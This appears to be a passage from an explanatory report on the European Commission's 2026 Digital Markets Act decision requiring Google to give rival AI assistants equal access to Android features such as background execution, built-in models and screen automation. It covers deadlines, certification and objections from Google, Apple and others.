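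The European Commission opened this case on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures on 27 April. The final decision is binding but does not find that Google broke the law. This procedure cannot lead to a fine and is separate from an investigation into non-compliance, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

| Latest date | What Google must do |
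|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft terms for certifying AI services |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and start accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Open the features to rivals, in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their wake words at once, in Android 19 |

### The eleven features

Google may require certification for five of the features, which the decision calls restricted:

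| Group | Feature | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| | Always-on listening for a wake word | No |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the device | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Set tasks inside other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
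| | Screen automation, in which the assistant operates other apps | Yes |
| | Changing system settings | Yes |
| Resources | Use of the phone's built-in AI models | No |
| | Running the rival's own AI models | No |
| | Background execution | No |

The Commission's decision covers 11 features, but Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12. It lists access to Google's own services, such as Gmail, as a separate feature under the name "features for access to resources". The Commission uses that name for the whole last group of features and places access to Gmail and similar apps under set tasks inside other apps. The Commission's list of features open only to rivals that meet security and privacy criteria has five entries, but a news report by Foo describes all 11 features as restricted in this way.

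An assistant doesn't need certification to run in the background or use the phone's AI models, but it may need certification for screen automation, where it operates other apps in a separate virtual window while the user does something else. A mail assistant could therefore wake, read its own inbox and run a model without certification, but might need it to order groceries through a supermarket's app.

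### Background work and models in the draft and the final text

The Commission changed some of the rules on resources between April and July:

| Subject | Draft of April 2026 | Decision of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Background execution | Same access as Google's apps, under transparent and non-discriminatory rules | Same access, under transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory rules |
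| Special treatment of Google's apps in memory or execution | Users can reassign it to other apps | Not mentioned in the Commission's summary |
| Built-in models, including Gemini Nano | Available to all third parties | Access equal to that of Google's services, for example in performance |
| Rivals' own models | Same privileged programming interfaces as AICore, or equivalent ones | Same functions as AICore's models, except those that only internal parts of the system can use |
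| Preferred access to hardware for one app's model | Users can grant it | Not mentioned in the Commission's summary |

The rule on built-in models is directly relevant to AICore's quotas and its block on background requests. Rivals should be able to call Gemini Nano from the background if Google's own features can, but the block can stay if Google's features also have to wait until the user opens them. Keeping the size of the quotas secret would also fit poorly with rules that have to be transparent and precise.

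The exception for internal parts of the system could weaken the rule on rivals' own models. Suppose Google lets an internal component keep a model in memory overnight, and Gemini benefits without having that privilege itself. Google could argue that the exception covers this, although a rival's model would have to reload at every wake-up. The Commission could reply that rivals' models must have the same hardware and background conditions as Google's. The Commission's summary does not settle which argument would win.

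### Limits for battery life and device integrity

Article 6(7) allows "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the operating system. According to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, the draft kept conditions from an earlier decision about Apple. Such measures had to apply equally to the gatekeeper's own services, outsiders had to be able to verify them, and the Commission had to receive four weeks' notice. The Commission's summary of the final decision repeats the necessity and proportionality test but does not mention battery life as a reason for limiting background work.

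Google can probably still set such limits if they also apply to Gemini. The decision gives rivals only the same access as Google's own apps, and it expects rules to govern that access. If Gemini and its rivals each got ten minutes of background work every four hours, Google would not be denying rivals anything it gave Gemini, so it would not need the integrity exception.

Google would need the exception to impose a limit only on rivals. Battery life would be a weak argument for such a limit because a flat battery is inconvenient but leaves the operating system intact. Overheating is a better argument because it can affect the whole device, but the same load from Gemini would heat the phone just as much.

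Google must also make the features work on other manufacturers' Android phones. Manufacturers can customise Android unless their changes interfere with effective access. A battery manager that killed rival assistants but let Gemini keep running would probably break that condition. Enforcement may be slow. When the DMA required Google to let users choose a browser and search engine, Google argued that it did not control how manufacturers presented the choice, and Wolters Kluwer reports that full implementation took another year.

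### Objections to the decision

Google objects mainly on privacy and security grounds. In a blog post quoted by PhoneArena, it warned that the order could undermine "vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans". According to Foo, Google also said that it had repeatedly offered ways to protect users and that the Commission had discounted evidence of harm. The Commission responds that users must consent to each kind of access, that EU privacy and security law still applies, and that Google can require certification for the most sensitive features.

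On 28 September 2026, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert. A challenge does not suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension, so the 2027 deadlines still apply. In *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, Sood (2026) mainly links Google's privacy argument to a separate order to share search data. That argument has little bearing on whether a rival assistant should get as much background time as Gemini.

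Apple, Google's main competitor in phones, made the most detailed objection about resources. It told the Commission that the draft would stop an operating system from balancing power, heat and speed, because the system would have to follow fixed rules and let users give some apps preferred access (Apple, 2026). Apple has its own interest in the matter, since Article 6(7) also applies to iOS.

Apple's argument is only partly convincing. A published rule can still respond to conditions, for example by making every background model call wait when the phone is hotter than a set temperature. Letting the user prefer one assistant also doesn't stop the system from arbitrating, because the preference can set that assistant's share. But precise public rules would exclude some useful methods. Some Android phones, for example, use machine-learning models to sort apps into standby buckets, and those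 models' decisions are hard to describe in advance.

Apple also warned about several assistants listening for wake words at once, citing a finding that wake-word recognition takes about half of an Amazon Echo's processor time. Phones do this work on a small low-power chip, so the figure is weak evidence about their battery use. False alarms are a more serious concern, because each one can wake the main processor, and the draft left each app's developer to confirm detections. The draft accepted that the chip's capacity might limit how many assistants could listen, but it set no minimum number.

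The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a trade group for app developers, asked what Android should do when requests exceed the phone's capacity. In its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026), ACT complained that the draft measures on context-aware intelligence did not let Android take battery power or overheating into account. It also suggested that Google might cut its own services' computing power so that it could offer rivals the same reduced amount. ACT expected this to make phones worse for users, but the cut could be an improvement for background work if Google had been giving Gemini more computing power than it needed.

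Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical blog post, calls the required background access "unfettered". That overstates the decision, which provides for access under rules. The post is more persuasive about what could happen if Google left Gemini unrestricted, since rivals would then be entitled to run without limits too. They might run large models on the phone to cut their own server costs, which would drain the user's battery.

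According to the same post, the most likely outcome is that no major assistant will use the new features, because they will exist only in the EU and only on Android. Apple built tools for rival browser engines on iOS to comply with the DMA, but no company has released such an engine there. This comparison is at most weak evidence, because an assistant may be easier to adapt than a browser engine. According to the post, Google might also remove Gemini's special access in the EU instead of extending it to others, though the decision probably doesn't permit this.

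### Certification and Google's discretion

Other critics think the Commission gave Google too much control. Google must design the certification process. Google and independent certifiers will assess applications, and each assessment must finish within four weeks. But Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also suspend an assistant's access to the restricted features if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm.

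Some of the criteria are hard to test. For example, an assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and assessors could easily disagree about whether it met either condition. In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission had insisted that a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefited from Article 6(7). Wolters Kluwer suggests that the change is most likely because the Commission sees AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches in the Apple case.

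Certification is unlikely to reduce battery drain much. The criteria that Wolters Kluwer describes concern capability, security and the developer's reputation, and background execution is not a restricted feature. An assistant that lost its certificate could still run in the background and use the phone's models. Google would have to limit its energy use through the general background rules, which must also apply to Gemini.

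### What equal treatment requires

The same quota rules can give two assistants very different amounts of background time. Under Android's standby buckets, for example, an assistant in the active bucket can run jobs for eight times as long as one in the working set. If the home button opens Gemini by default, people may use it more and keep it in the active bucket. A rival with fewer users gets less background time, which may make it harder to attract more users.

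Exemptions matter at least as much. If Gemini had the exemption that preinstalled system apps typically get, a quota set for both assistants would limit only the rival, however generous it was. An exemption for "all preinstalled assistants" would exclude any rival installed from the app store, even though it sounds neutral. The Commission has ruled out making access depend on whether an assistant holds a default role, and the same reasoning should apply to preinstallation.

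Equal quotas also require the system to meter each assistant's energy use in the same way. Suppose Gemini and a rival may each use 5% of the battery, or 2,700 joules, a day. The rival runs its own model, and the system counts all the energy against the rival's quota. If Gemini uses the built-in model and the system attributes the model's energy use to AICore, Gemini can use far more than 2,700 joules without reaching its limit.

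The European Commission requires Google's solution for rivals to be "equally effective" to its own, which goes beyond applying identical rules. It used the same phrase in its measures for Apple. The wording suggests a comparison of results, which could also reveal unintended differences. Wolters Kluwer cites research showing that when several models compete for the same accelerator, low-priority tasks slow down disproportionately. Google could therefore offer Gemini and a rival assistant the same accelerator and still favour Gemini by giving its tasks higher priority.

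A tester could install Gemini and a rival assistant on phones of the same model, give both assistants the same half-hourly task for two weeks, and record how many of each assistant's 672 runs started on time and how long each model call waited. If Gemini started 95% of its runs within five minutes and the rival only 60%, Google would have to explain the gap. The phones would need to be used in similar ways, because Android's standby buckets depend on usage.

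The comparison should cover the resources each assistant can use, not how much it achieves with them. If a rival's model uses three times as much energy per summary as Gemini's, it will produce a third as many summaries from the same 2,700 joules. Giving the rival 8,100 joules to match Gemini's output would use 15% of the battery and remove the rival developer's reason to build a more efficient model.

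Results will matter more because the final text often requires the same functions without naming the programming interface that must provide them. Outsiders can check whether a named interface exists and works, but showing that two assistants get the same treatment requires measuring their behaviour. The Apple decision included figures for delay and bandwidth in one Wi-Fi feature, while the Android draft had few such figures. The Commission also dropped a requirement for Google to supply public versions of most of its progress reports automatically, so rivals may have to collect much of the evidence themselves.
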